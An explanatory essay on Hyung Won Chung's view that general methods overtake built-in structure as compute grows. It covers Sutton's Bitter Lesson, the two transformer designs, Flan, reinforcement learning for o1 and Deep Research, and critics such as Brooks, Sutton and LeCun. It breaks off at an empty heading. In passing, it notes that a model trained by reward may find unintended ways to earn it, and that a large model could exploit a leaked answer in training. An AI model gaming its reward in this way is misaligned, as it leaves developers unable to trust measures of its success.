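# Hyung Won Chung on scaling: the influence and criticism of his research philosophy

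## Chung's argument and its source in the Bitter Lesson

Hyung Won Chung is an AI researcher who earned his PhD at MIT, worked at Google Brain and OpenAI, and joined Meta's superintelligence lab in 2025. He argues that general methods keep improving as computing power grows and eventually outperform methods with built-in human assumptions. He concludes that researchers should remove such assumptions as computing power gets cheaper.

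Compute is the amount of calculation used to train or run a model. Researchers count it in FLOPs, which are single arithmetic operations. Structure, or inductive bias, is an assumption about the problem that people build into a model or its training, which limits what the model can learn. For example, a convolutional network applies the same small filter at every position, on the assumption that a cat looks the same wherever it appears in the image. A general method has few built-in assumptions and keeps improving as compute and data grow.

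Nearly all of today's language models are transformers, neural networks in which the elements of a sequence exchange information through attention. They learn mainly by next-token prediction, which means predicting the next piece of text from the text before it. The loss measures their error on that task. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts the loss from a model's size, data and training compute. The scaling hypothesis is the much stronger claim that enlarging present kinds of model is enough, or nearly enough, for human-level AI. Chung's argument does not depend on this hypothesis, because someone can think that compute favours general methods and still expect researchers to give up the transformer one day.

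### Sutton's essay

Chung's argument comes from Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, which trains systems by rewarding results without specifying how to reach them. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) reviewed 70 years of AI research and concluded that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He argues that the price of computation falls exponentially, yet most researchers work as if their computing power were fixed, in which case adding human knowledge would be one of the few ways to improve a program. But in little more time than a typical research project takes, far more compute becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that can't.

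Sutton draws his evidence from the history of four fields. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search through possible moves, which dismayed researchers who had tried to encode human understanding of the game. Search succeeded in Go 20 years later, combined with learning by self-play. In speech recognition, statistical models won a 1970s competition sponsored by DARPA, the US military's research agency, beating entries that drew on knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. In computer vision, researchers first wrote programs that looked for edges and simple solids, then dropped them for neural networks. In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helped at first each time and pleased the researchers who added it, but progress then levelled off and the breakthrough came from large-scale search or learning. He concluded that researchers should stop building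 in "how we think we think" and build only methods that can make discoveries for themselves.

Sutton chose his four cases in hindsight, so they cannot show that the pattern always holds, and he does not look for exceptions. The vision case also fits the pattern less well than the others, because the winning networks use "only the notions of convolution and certain kinds of invariances", and both are built-in structure. In 2019, then, Sutton recommended less built-in knowledge without settling how much to keep. Chung, who works on the language models that Sutton has since criticised, took up that question.

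### The Stanford lecture

On 11 April 2024, Chung gave a lecture titled "Shaping the Future of AI from the History of Transformer" in a Stanford seminar course on transformers (Stanford, 2024). He called Sutton's essay the most important piece of writing in AI (*Stanford CS25*). He also told the audience that he was sharing an opinion and did not claim to be correct.

Chung began with a chart of Sutton's, covering more than a century, that showed how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. He read from it a tenfold rise every five years, or a doubling about every 18 months. When he and his OpenAI colleague Jason Wei took questions at the end of their *Stanford CS25* session, a listener objected that Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistors on a chip, was ending. Chung called Moore's law "a red herring". He said that what matters is available compute, which graphics chips and lower-precision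 arithmetic had kept growing. He suggested wiring a settled model design directly into chips. The listener pointed out that this would not by itself give exponential growth, and Chung answered, half joking, that machines would soon be better than people at designing chips. He also named energy as a possible limit. His premise is thus an extrapolation from a very long trend, and nothing he offered guarantees that the trend will continue.

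Chung also argued that researchers commonly take a theory of how people think, express it mathematically and teach it to the machine, even though the theory is a guess, because nobody knows how people think at a low level. While compute is scarce, the guess is a useful shortcut because it leaves the model less to learn. Later it becomes a bottleneck because it limits the model's freedom to learn something better.

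Chung's argument is weakest where it moves from ignorance to harm. Our ignorance of how we think shows only that an assumption about thinking may be wrong. Plenty of structure also concerns the world and has little to do with the mind, like the convolutional network's assumption about cats. When a listener raised such invariances, Chung replied that they reflect how people think they see, and that the convolutional one was by now "hurting" models. He went further than Sutton, who had counted convolution among the successful methods. But Chung also said he would settle the matter by trying the model without the invariance and seeing whether it scales better. That experiment would be a valid test even if we understood our own thinking perfectly.

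Chung's main refinement of Sutton concerns when to add structure and when to remove it. He plotted performance against compute for three methods. The method with the most structure leads early, then levels off. One with less structure starts badly but overtakes it. A third, with even less structure, needs more compute than anyone has yet, so choosing it today would be a mistake. Chung argues that researchers should add the best amount of structure for the compute, data and algorithms they have, then remove it as compute grows. In his experience they rarely remove it, because they can publish a paper on a clever addition but get very little credit for a removal. He later summarized this attitude as "Don't teach. Incentivize."

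This gives laboratories practical guidance for their current work, which Sutton's essay hardly does. It also makes the thesis harder to refute, because whenever a structured method performs better, a defender can reply that there is not enough compute yet.

### A worked example

As an invented example of the crossing, suppose that at compute C a structured method has a loss of 2 + C^(−0.5) and a general method has a loss of 1 + 4C^(−0.25). The general method's loss approaches its limit more slowly, but that limit is 1 rather than 2.

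| Compute C | Years, at tenfold per five years | Structured loss | General loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3.00 | 5.00 |
| 10 | 5 | 2.32 | 3.25 |
| 100 | 10 | 2.10 | 2.26 |
| 1,000 | 15 | 2.03 | 1.71 |

The curves meet where x² − 4x + 1 = 0, with x standing for C^(−0.25). This gives x = 2 − √3, or about 0.268, so C is about 194. At Chung's rate, C takes roughly 11.4 years to grow from 1 to 194.

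Every head-to-head test during those eleven years favours the structured method, but someone who looked at the slopes would learn more. Between C = 10 and C = 100, the general method's loss falls by 0.98 and the structured method's by 0.22. In his half of the session, Wei had likewise advised the students to plot the scaling curve because they could learn little from a single point. However, the date of the crossing is sensitive to the constants chosen. If the 4 were an 8, the curves would meet near C = 3,840, almost 18 years out. If the general method's floor were 2 instead of 1, it would never catch up.

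*Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures* (Tay, Dehghani and colleagues, 2022), which Chung co-authored, found that the best model design does change with scale. It compared ten kinds of model at sizes from 15 million to 40 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). The plain transformer improved fastest with size, although it did not lead at every size. The Evolved Transformer, designed by an automated search, did well against it when both were small but lost ground as they grew. From the base size to the large one, the pretraining error measure fell by 2.7% for the Performer, which approximates attention to save compute, and by 8.4% for the plain transformer.

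*How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?* (Chen, Ni and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much compute one such crossing would take. Most models that handle both images and text pass the image through a separate, already trained visual encoder. The study compared these models with ones that learn from raw pixels. The raw-pixel models did worse across the whole measured range, and at the largest budget they needed about 1.6 times the compute to reach the same loss on multimodal data. But their loss fell faster as compute increased, and the fitted curves, when extrapolated, meet near 6 × 10^21 FLOPs, less than a thousandth of the compute used to train a recent flagship model. For tasks that depend on fine perception, such as captioning, the crossing comes at a much larger budget. Even so, the result is close to the picture Chung drew.

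### Two transformer designs

Chung's own test case was the design of the transformer. The original 2017 version is an encoder-decoder. To translate an English sentence into German, it splits the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each into a vector. The encoder processes the English with two-way attention, in which every token draws on all the others. The decoder writes the German one token at a time, and each token draws only on those before it. A decoder-only model, the design of GPT-3 and most of its successors, has a single stack of layers. It treats the input and answer as one sequence, which it continues token by token.

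Chung showed that four changes turn an encoder-decoder into something almost identical to a decoder-only model:

- Cross-attention. The decoder consults the input through a separate attention block. In a decoder-only model ordinary self-attention does this job too, so merge the two.
- Parameters. Encoder and decoder each have their own weights. A decoder-only model applies one set to input and answer alike, so share them.
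- Layers. Every decoder layer draws on the encoder's final layer. In a decoder-only model each layer draws on the same layer's version of the input, so reconnect them.
- Direction. Make attention over the input one-way.

He then asked what each piece of structure had been for. Separate weights made sense for translation, with one set for English and one for German, but a general model ought to combine what it learns in the two languages. They make even less sense in a chat, because the answer in one turn becomes part of the input in the next. Drawing only on the encoder's last layer might create a bottleneck in a very deep network, though Chung had seen no harm from it at 24 layers. Two-way attention had helped a lot on a question-answering test in 2018, but he thought it mattered little at scale, based on what he called "highly anecdotal" experience.

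Two-way attention also requires more computation in chat. With one-way attention, the vectors for earlier text never change, so the system can store them and process only the new text. With two-way attention, every earlier token can draw on the latest message, so the system has to encode the whole conversation again each turn. Over ten turns of equal length, a two-way model encodes 55 turns' worth of text, while a one-way model encodes ten. *Block-Based Double Decoders* (Alexander, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) likewise notes that a two-way encoder can't reuse stored work on a shared opening once the text after it changes. This is Chung's strongest point, although it concerns the computation needed to serve a model and has no bearing on what the model can learn.

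### Why Flan-T5 gained more

One result seemed to favour the older encoder-decoder design. In 2022 Chung, Wei and others at Google published the Flan work on instruction fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on tasks phrased as instructions. The survey *Large Language Models* (2024) reports that the training collection had 1,836 tasks from 473 datasets (Chung said 1,832 in the lecture) and that the largest Flan-PaLM, a decoder-only model, gained 9.4% on average. Flan-T5 is an encoder-decoder with at most 11 billion parameters, according to the catalogue *Transformer models* (2023). Chung recalled that the team spent 99% of its time on PaLM and about three days on T5, but that T5 gained much more.

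Chung attributed the encoder-decoder's advantage to the length of the answers. Academic tasks tend to pair a long input with a short answer, because long answers are hard to grade. An encoder-decoder is designed on the assumption that the input and answer are different kinds of thing, which was true of this data. People want long answers in ordinary use, so by his reasoning the advantage should fade there.

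Chung offered this as a hypothesis, and an earlier paper he co-wrote suggests another possible explanation, the pretraining objective. In *What Language Model Architecture and Pretraining Objective Work Best for Zero-Shot Generalization?*, Wang, Roberts and colleagues (2022) trained both designs on 168 billion tokens with about equal compute, which gave the encoder-decoder 11 billion parameters and the decoder-only model 4.8 billion. Right after pretraining, the decoder-only model scored higher, with 44.2% against 39.9% on one set of tests where guessing scores 32.9%. After fine-tuning on many tasks, the encoder-decoder scored higher, but only if it had been pretrained to fill in missing spans of text. An encoder-decoder pretrained to continue a text did significantly worse after the same fine-tuning. Because the tasks were the same, the length of inputs and answers cannot explain that difference.

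T5 learned to fill in missing spans of text, while PaLM learned to predict the next token. Wang and colleagues also note that a model trained only to fill in spans is unfit to answer prompts, so T5 probably started lower and had more to gain. None of these papers tests this on Flan itself, but it seems at least as good an explanation as length.

### The listener's objection

After the lecture, a listener asked whether sharing parameters and restricting attention might count as more structure, since they leave the model less freedom. Chung granted that this was "somewhat subjective", but he still thought the encoder-decoder made the stronger assumption that input and target are different, whereas a decoder-only model just deals with a sequence.

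I think is not a phrase that settles this, but the logic of the two designs goes some way.

An encoder-decoder could in principle learn to make its two sets of weights equal, so it can represent everything a version with shared weights can, and more. A model with two-way attention could learn to ignore later tokens, but a one-way model cannot learn to use them. Chung objected in the lecture that structure limits the machine's degrees of freedom. By that measure, the decoder-only design has more structure, in both its shared weights and its one-way attention. In his reply, he switches to counting assumptions about the problem. But sharing weights also assumes that the input and answer are alike enough for one set to serve both. According to *Beyond Decoder-only* (2025), one can describe a decoder-only model as an encoder-decoder with shared parameters, or an encoder-decoder as a one-stack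 model with a sharper division of labour.

Chung's earlier papers mostly support the listener's view. In *Rethinking embedding coupling in pre-trained language models*, Chung, Févry and colleagues (2020) studied models that use one table both to turn tokens into vectors and to turn vectors back into tokens. They wrote that sharing the table "constrains the model". Separating the two tables raised the average score only from 62.3 to 62.7, but it let them resize each table and use the saved parameters for more layers, which brought the score to 66.2.

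Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, found that most proposed changes to the transformer bring no real improvement. Sharing weights across layers lowered the score on SuperGLUE, a language-understanding test, from 71.66 to 64.50 with the number of operations unchanged. But that model also had far fewer parameters, and the team tested only encoder-decoders, so the result does not bear directly on Chung's comparison. Tay and colleagues came closer to that comparison with a model that shared weights both across layers and between encoder and decoder. It got worse as it grew, and they thought the sharing between encoder and decoder might be part of the reason.

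### Later comparisons

Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Encoder-Decoder or Decoder-Only?*, ran the comparison missing from Chung's lecture, testing both designs at sizes from 150 million to 8 billion parameters. The encoder-decoder did slightly better at low compute and the decoder-only model did better at higher compute, as Chung would predict. But the gap was small and narrowed again as compute grew. After fine-tuning on the Flan collection, the encoder-decoder matched or beat the decoder-only model and ran faster. In *Encoder-Decoder Gemma* (2025), an encoder-decoder with 2 billion parameters in each stack similarly led by about 7% after instruction tuning.

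The evidence on two-way attention conflicts. Wang and colleagues saw no meaningful change when they switched it on only for fine-tuning, which agrees with Chung's anecdote, but Zhang and colleagues saw substantial gains from the same switch. Chen and colleagues found that two-way attention among the parts of an image helped more as compute increased, in models from which they had removed the visual encoder.

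When decoder-only models do better in pretraining, the training task may be the reason. A decoder-only model learns from every token, while the encoder-decoder that Zhang and colleagues trained used half of each text as input and learned only from the other half. Alexander and colleagues built a model that keeps two separate stacks but learns from every token. At 100 million parameters, its loss was about 0.2 higher than a decoder-only model's, while an ordinary encoder-decoder's was about 0.7 higher. These are tiny models, but separate weights do not seem to have been the main cause of the gap. With another training task, the ranking can flip. Diffusion language models fill in masked text instead of writing strictly from left to right, and they need several times the compute of ordinary language models. In the experiments of *Revisiting the 16x Pretraining Compute Gap between Diffusion and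 Autoregressive Language Models* (2026), switching from a decoder-only to an encoder-decoder design cut that compute multiple from 9.6 to 7.8 in one setting and from 5.9 to 4.6 in another.

Chung said something similar himself. When asked which structure researchers should drop next, he pointed to the training objective and said architecture was not the bottleneck. The objective treats one continuation as correct and every other as wrong, which is a poor assumption when the request is for a poem. His answer fits the later experiments better than the lecture's main example does.

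A researcher can sometimes recognise "less structure" before the results are in. A model without a visual encoder has less built into it than the same model with one. The two transformer designs are harder to rank because each is freer than the other in some respect, and the label "less structured" went to the one that had already proved more successful. In such cases researchers can train small models and compare the slopes of their scaling curves, but the prediction then rests on those measurements rather than on a judgement about structure. Even the measurements can mislead when the next model is only slightly larger. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026), only two of 20 newer modifications passed a strict statistical test at 1.2 billion parameters, and one of the two failed to train at 3 billion in all three attempts.

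## How the view spread among researchers

Chung may have influenced the field by reaching a large audience, by changing particular researchers' minds, or by applying his view to the systems he helped build. Each kind of influence needs its own evidence, because a popular lecture may persuade nobody and a system can fit his view without having been influenced by it.

### The lectures

The public could attend the Stanford lecture in person or over Zoom, and the organisers planned to post a recording on YouTube. In spring 2024 Stanford reported that the course had around 1 million YouTube views, about half of them for a single session by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. Chung therefore had a popular platform, but the figure covers the whole course and gives little indication of how many people watched him.

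Because the field moves too fast to follow, Chung advised students in his abstract to spend less energy on catching up with the latest developments and to "study the change itself", starting with the force behind it, which he took to be cheaper compute. Students could use this way of thinking about AI without running any experiments of their own.

Chung used the same abstract for a lecture in Mayur Naik's course on large language models at the University of Pennsylvania. Turing's event page for a sponsored Zoom stream, *Shaping the Future of AI from the History of Transformer*, lists 36 attendees, not including the students in the room. His biography on that page mentions o1, the reasoning model that OpenAI first released as a preview in September 2024, so the lecture probably took place after the one at Stanford.

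### "Don't teach. Incentivize"

In a talk at MIT titled "Don't teach. Incentivize", Chung argued that we want AI systems to have too many skills to teach one by one. He said researchers should instead give the model an objective that makes general skills worth learning.

An invented example shows why the number of tasks matters. Suppose a model needs 1 unit of capacity to learn each task separately. A general skill takes up 900 units but reduces the capacity needed for each task to 0.1 units. Learning n tasks separately takes n units, while learning them with the general skill takes 900 + 0.1n units.

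| Number of tasks | Separate learning | General skill |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 901 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 100,900 |

The model does better to learn a separate trick for each task when there are only ten, but with a million tasks it saves nearly 90% of the capacity by learning the general skill, even without being told what that skill is. The example assumes that the tasks have a skill in common, that capacity is scarce, and that training finds the solution that uses less of it. A much larger model would have room for more separate tricks, so the pressure to generalise lasts only if the range of tasks grows too.

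Next-token prediction trains a model on an enormous number of tasks. To predict the next word of a textbook, a model may need to complete a sum. In a film review it may need to judge whether the critic liked the film, and in a bilingual document it may need to translate. The training objective is always the same, but the model can do well across all this text only by learning many different skills.

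Jason Wei made the same point in his half of the Stanford session, where he described next-word prediction as "massive multi-task learning". He used this idea to explain how some abilities can be emergent even though scaling laws describe a loss that falls smoothly. Emergent abilities are absent in smaller models, appear in larger ones and are hard to predict from the smaller ones. If the loss is an average over a huge number of tasks, a few of them can improve suddenly at any given size while the average hardly changes.

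Reinforcement learning provides a more direct incentive. In a typical setup for mathematics, the model writes out its reasoning and an answer, a program checks the answer, and training makes the kind of reasoning that led to correct answers more likely. The alternative is to train the model to imitate solutions written by people, which ties it to the methods those people used. According to a summary of a talk by three of o1's developers, OpenAI's *Learning to Reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 developed skills such as breaking a problem into smaller steps and correcting errors through reinforcement learning.

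Next-token prediction covers almost anything people have written about, but it rewards a skill only when that skill helps predict text. Reinforcement learning rewards success directly, which limits it to tasks that someone can grade.

In April 2024, Chung called the training objective the bottleneck because it rests on the assumption that only one continuation is right. Rewarding the result removes that assumption, since a model can earn the reward by any route to a correct answer. Developers still build in their own assumptions when they choose the tasks and define success, and a model may find unintended ways to earn the reward.

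The slogan also departs from Chung's best-known work at Google. Flan gave the model a correct answer for each example, which is teaching in the ordinary sense. It fits the slogan only in its breadth, since the team hoped that training on many tasks would produce a general ability to follow instructions. Chung therefore changed his own practice, as well as advising others, when he moved from supplying answers to rewarding results.

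### o1 and Deep Research

Chung has worked on scaling for most of his career. On his website, he writes that at Google Brain he worked on "whatever bottleneck stood in the way of further scaling", including T5X, a software system for training large models. He moved to OpenAI in 2023 and turned to reasoning and agents (models that carry out a task over many steps). He also says he led the training of Codex mini, a smaller coding model.

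Chung was one of the central researchers on o1, a large project that other people led. OpenAI's credits list him and Wei among 21 foundational contributors, in alphabetical order, but don't describe his specific work. Seven other people are listed under leadership, with Jerry Tworek in overall charge, and nearly 50 more as core contributors.

He had a more prominent place in Deep Research, an agent that searches the web for 5 to 30 minutes and writes a report. The credits of OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025) list him as one of nine foundational contributors and one of 13 core research contributors. He is the only person on both lists. Isa Fulford and Zhiqing Sun were the research leads.

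The design of Deep Research fits the MIT talk closely. OpenAI trained it end to end with reinforcement learning on hard browsing and reasoning tasks, using the same methods as for o1. The model learned to plan a search, react to what it found and backtrack when a line of inquiry failed. The usual alternative was a workflow that engineers designed in advance. The model might write five queries, summarise the results and check the summary. Such a workflow is structure in Chung's sense, because it assumes the engineers know the right order of steps. In Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI’s Deep Research Team on Why End-to-End Training is the Future*, Fulford and her colleague Josh Tobin likewise contrast end-to-end training with "rigid operational graphs".

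Deep Research's results were good for early 2025. It answered 26.6% of the questions correctly on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge in more than 100 subjects, compared with 9.1% for o1. On GAIA, a set of real-world questions, it averaged 67.4% on a single attempt, above the previous best of 63.6%. But on Humanity's Last Exam, Deep Research could browse the web and run Python code, which would help any model, and it ran on a version of the newer o3. The approach worked, but OpenAI did not publish a comparison between end-to-end training and a fixed workflow built on the same model, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from removing structure.

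It is harder to say whether Chung's philosophy caused any of this. He made his remark about the training objective only five months before the o1 preview came out, when OpenAI was probably well into the project. The remark may have been a public hint about work he and his colleagues were already doing. OpenAI could also have pursued reinforcement learning without Chung's influence, since other people there had their own reasons to try it. Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI’s o1 Research Team* describes the combination of language models with reinforcement learning in the style of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, as "a holy grail for many leading AI labs".

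### The move to Meta

In July 2025 Chung and Wei left OpenAI together for Meta. They had also moved together from Google to OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *Meta hires two more leading OpenAI researchers for its superalignment team* (2025), which cites reporting by Wired. (Meta calls it a superintelligence team.) Meta had by then hired at least ten OpenAI researchers, including Chung and Wei, according to Sherwood News' *Two more top OpenAI researchers defect to Meta*.

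Meta had good reason to hire them regardless of what it thought of Chung's lectures. TechCrunch's *Inside OpenAI’s quest to make AI do anything for you* describes the 21 foundational researchers behind o1 as the most sought-after talent in the business less than a year after the model's release. Sherwood News suggests that some recruits also wanted to keep working with close collaborators at a company that was spending tens of billions of dollars on data centres. Such spending would appeal to someone who thinks progress depends on compute, but this is a journalist's guess about the recruits in general, and Chung has not given it as his reason.

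Chung appears to have stayed at Meta. IQ.wiki's *Hyung Won Chung*, a profile online in May 2026, lists him as a research scientist at Meta Superintelligence Labs, although a wiki is weak evidence for someone's current job. His three lectures all date from his years at OpenAI, so they don't show whether he has revised his view since.

### Wei's testimony

Wei is the most obvious person to ask whether Chung changed anyone's mind. The two appeared on stage together at Stanford, and Chung's website lists at least ten papers they co-authored. *Thoughts*, the index of essays on Wei's website, includes "Hyung Won" (2023) and "People who influenced me" (2024).

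Wei named an essay after Chung, which suggests that Chung mattered to him but doesn't show that Chung converted him to scaling. Wei wrote "What work withstands the bitter lesson" in 2022, when both men were at Google, so he was thinking about Sutton's argument well before Chung's Stanford lecture. They could have developed the view together. Their Stanford talks suggest this, since Wei's account of next-word prediction provides the mechanism missing from Chung's slogan.

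A tribute from Wei, however warm, would be evidence of Chung's influence on only one close collaborator. Evidence of wider influence would have to come from researchers who had never worked with Chung and who said that one of his lectures had changed what they chose to work on.

The word "incentivize" is weaker evidence of Chung's influence. In *Scaling Axes toward the Frontier of Agentic Intelligence*, a lecture at the University of Washington in April 2026, Kim cites four papers from 2025 with some form of the word in their titles. The best known is the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek's report on its R1 model, subtitled "Incentivizing Reasoning Capability in LLMs via Reinforcement Learning". A 2024 paper from Meta on a similar subject has "Teaching" in its title instead. Chung may have helped popularize the word, but it is also a natural way to talk about rewards, and its use in the other three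 titles could have come from DeepSeek's. One of the three, on whether reinforcement learning "really" incentivizes reasoning, reads like a reply to DeepSeek's title.

### What researchers had already learned

By the time Chung gave his Stanford lecture, researchers had other reasons to believe in general methods and compute. Sutton had published his essay in 2019. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published scaling laws for language models, which let laboratories estimate in advance how much they would gain from a larger model. GPT-3 followed that year and could do many tasks from a few examples in its prompt. By 2022 Google had trained PaLM, with Chung on the team, and Meta had built OPT, its own large language model. These companies were spending heavily on scale two years before the lecture, so the lecture can't have persuaded them to start.

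The case for reinforcement learning was also old. Kim traces it through AlphaGo Zero, which learned Go in 2017 from self-play without human games, and several papers from 2022 and 2023 in which language models were trained on reasoning that could be checked against correct answers. Kim concludes that "search and learning" are the methods that keep scaling with computation, which is Sutton's conclusion almost word for word. Chung's name does not appear on the slides, even though Kim works partly at Meta's superintelligence lab.

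This is only one lecture, and academic slides mostly cite papers. Chung's papers from Google are about particular models and experiments. He set out his general philosophy in talks, which people often don't cite when they pick up an idea from them. The omission is therefore weak evidence about whether Kim or anyone else had heard him. The dates are better evidence, and they suggest that the field's belief in scale came from Sutton, the scaling laws and GPT-3.

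Chung popularised this view more than he originated it, and he credited Sutton at Stanford. His own contribution was to turn a historical observation into practical advice about when to add structure and when to remove it, and to direct attention to the training objective. Sutton's essay and the 2020 scaling laws offered less guidance on choosing an objective. Someone could accept both and simply train a larger model on next-token prediction, as most laboratories did until about 2024.

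Kim's list of open questions is nonetheless close to Chung's reasoning. People still design most scaffolds, the software around an AI agent that decides when a model should search, call a tool or hand work to another copy of itself. Kim asks whether a model could build its own scaffold and decide how to allocate the compute.

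## Objections from critics of pure scaling

Critics of scaling often have different claims in mind, and an argument against one may leave the others standing. Three claims need separate names:

- The general-methods claim: given enough compute, methods with few built-in assumptions beat methods with many.
- The scaling hypothesis: enlarging today's language models is enough, or nearly enough, for human-level AI.
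- The scale-only claim: nothing but scale matters, so researchers have little left to design.

Chung argues for the general-methods claim. At Stanford, he asked whether researchers should start with the least structure possible and answered "obviously no". He credited much of the field's progress to adding the right structure for the compute available, which contradicts the scale-only claim. He also thought the transformer might become a bottleneck for models that combine text with other kinds of data, so he did not commit to the scaling hypothesis. However, after calling cheaper compute the dominant force in AI research but not the only one, he added that "we can probably neglect the other ones". He was explaining how to predict the field's direction, but a listener could easily have concluded that nothing else matters.

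### Human design moves elsewhere

About a week after Sutton published his essay, the roboticist Rodney Brooks replied in *A Better Lesson* that AI still depended on human ingenuity and that researchers had only changed where they applied it. His main example was the convolutional network, which people designed to recognize an object anywhere in the frame. He thought that making the network learn this from data instead would take many orders of magnitude more computation.

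Brooks also described a network for self-driving cars that mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign. People don't make this error, he argued, because they know that stop signs are red and can recognise red in almost any light. The network had no such ability built in, and tens of millions of images were too few to learn it from. Developers could collect and label more images, but Brooks called this "sleight of hand" because people would then be putting their own knowledge into the labels.

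On images, Chung answered that built-in invariance now hurts. He added that machines may learn to see in a completely different way from people, which did not worry him. The raw-pixel experiments by Chen and colleagues test his claim only indirectly, because they removed a trained visual encoder rather than convolution itself. Removing the encoder required extra compute, but far less than the many orders of magnitude Brooks cited. The models with the encoder still performed better, so saying that it hurts was premature in this case too.

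Sutton has since given a more general reply in Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, where he said that "fancy algorithms" still have a place under the Bitter Lesson, but they should improve with computation. On this reading, much of Brooks's criticism applies to the scale-only claim but not to the general-methods claim.

It still matters how often people have to repeat the design work. In 2019 Brooks could say that most machine learning problems needed their own network design, but that is much less true now that developers use transformers for text, images and code. The work on data, however, has grown. Developers build reinforcement learning environments with tasks that a program can grade. Some startups pay people to film themselves cooking and doing laundry with cameras strapped to their foreheads, according to Transformer's 2026 article *Scaling works. These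 researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*. Khurram Javed, Sutton's former student, made almost the same objection as Brooks when he asked who would produce the laboratories' synthetic training data if all their engineers went on vacation.

Before Chung suggested wiring a settled model design into chips, Brooks had also warned that such chips tie the hardware to one kind of solution. They would also make Chung's own advice harder to follow, because a laboratory that wanted to remove some structure from its models might have to replace its chips.

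Scaling itself took a lot of design. If each layer of a network makes the signal 10% stronger, the signal is nearly 14,000 times as strong after 100 layers. If each layer weakens it by 10% instead, less than a thirty-thousandth remains. Either way, training is likely to fail. Researchers dealt with this through residual connections, which let a layer add a change to its input instead of replacing it, and normalisation, which brings the signal back to a standard size. They also needed better training algorithms, such as Adam, which adjusts the step size for each parameter. Even then, a small bug could give a model a trace of the answer it was supposed to predict. A small model might never learn to exploit this leak, but a large one could, ruining an expensive training run.

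Most of this work removes obstacles to learning and assumes little about how people think, so it fits the general-methods claim. But it rules out the scale-only claim, because enlarging a network without these fixes would have gained little. Some assumptions about language have also survived. Attention alone ignores word order, so designers add a position encoding, and common versions favour nearby words. Such structure is compatible with Chung's argument as long as it still helps, but years of scaling have not yet made it a bottleneck.

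### Language models as the wrong thing to scale

Sutton made the general-methods claim famous and now uses it against language models. In Dwarkesh Patel's *Richard Sutton*, a podcast interview from September 2025, he argued that these models learn what a person would say, whereas an intelligent system should learn what will happen when it acts. It can then compare its prediction with the result. In Sutton's view, a language model has no real goal, so it gets no feedback in an ordinary conversation on whether its reply was right. He expects systems that learn from experience to overtake language models, as general methods overtook earlier methods that relied on human knowledge.

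Patel replied that imitation gives reinforcement learning a starting point. In a hypothetical example, a model earns a reward only for a correct proof. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, 10,000 attempts yield about ten successes to learn from. If it succeeds once in a trillion, the same number of attempts will almost certainly yield none, leaving nothing to reinforce. Pretraining on human text can raise the success rate enough for learning to begin.

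Sutton granted that researchers could in principle start with human knowledge and then let the system learn from experience. In practice, he said, they get locked into the human knowledge and lose to methods that scale better. o1 is some evidence against this generalisation, since its developers started with a language model and then turned to reinforcement learning.

By 2026 Sutton was calling language models both a positive and a negative example of the Bitter Lesson, because they use enormous amounts of compute but learn from the internet, which is finite and much smaller than the world. He told Sequoia Capital that fluent language was perhaps 20% or a quarter of intelligence. He also rejected synthetic data as "a big mistake", because a program that generates it can capture only a tiny part of the world. He and Javed have founded Oak Lab, a company to build agents that keep learning,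 so they have a commercial stake in this argument.

Their most specific complaint is that a language model's weights normally stay fixed once people start using it. Updating them after each new example damages what the model has already learned, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. Sutton proposes giving every weight its own learned step size, so that most weights barely change, and continually adding new units with random weights, whereas ordinary training introduces random weights only at the start. Javed thinks developers could apply these methods to language models, but they would have to train a new model from scratch.

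Javed had no objection to developers doing as much pretraining as they want. He also cited the coding tool Cursor, which updates its autocomplete model's weights using data from its users, as an existing case of continual learning. His position is therefore closer to Patel's than the episode's description of language models as a "dead end" suggests.

Chung partly agrees with this criticism, having objected to next-token prediction himself. At Stanford, he said he was interested in reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which a second model learns what people prefer and then scores the answers. He thought this objective had much less structure, but doubted that the existing method would scale well. Sutton's argument about human text also fits a pattern Chung describes, in which a shortcut later becomes a bottleneck.

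But the same pattern includes methods so general that they need more compute than anyone has yet, and learning everything from experience may be one of them. To show that there is now enough compute for it, Sutton would need a scaling curve on which it overtakes language models, and he offered none in either interview. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better.

Transformer quotes Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as saying that scaling language models will not be enough to reach human-level AI. His alternative is the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), which predicts an abstract summary of its data instead of the exact words or pixels, so it can ignore unimportant detail. LeCun wants to combine it with a system that acts and learns from the consequences. A robot running one version, V-JEPA 2, followed commands to move objects it had never seen before.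 His startup, AMI Labs, has raised over $1 billion.

LeCun's case depends on whether language models can learn how the world works, and the evidence is mixed. Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained an early GPT variant on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The model was never shown the board, but it developed an internal representation of it and used that representation to play. In a later study, transformers predicted driving directions in New York almost perfectly, but their internal map of the city was full of nonsensical routes. Next-token prediction can therefore produce a model of the world, but that model may be poor even when the predictions are accurate.

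Even if LeCun is right about language models, that would not refute the general-methods claim, because JEPA also learns its summaries from data. The head of one startup compared today's general-purpose world models, which predict how an environment will change, to GPT-2. They will need far more data to make the kind of improvement GPT-3 made over GPT-2, so their developers would have to scale too.

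Yuan Cao, a former DeepMind scientist, departs further from Sutton. He doubts that language models alone can invent anything truly new, and his company, Unreasonable Labs, combines them with symbolic reasoning, which applies explicit rules to defined concepts. In an early demonstration, its system was given the problem of designing a strong, flexible and light sheet, and it suggested a layered lattice like a butterfly's wing. Transformer's journalists gave the same problem to an ordinary language model, Claude Opus 4.8, and got a similar design that they thought looked passable.

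### Falling returns

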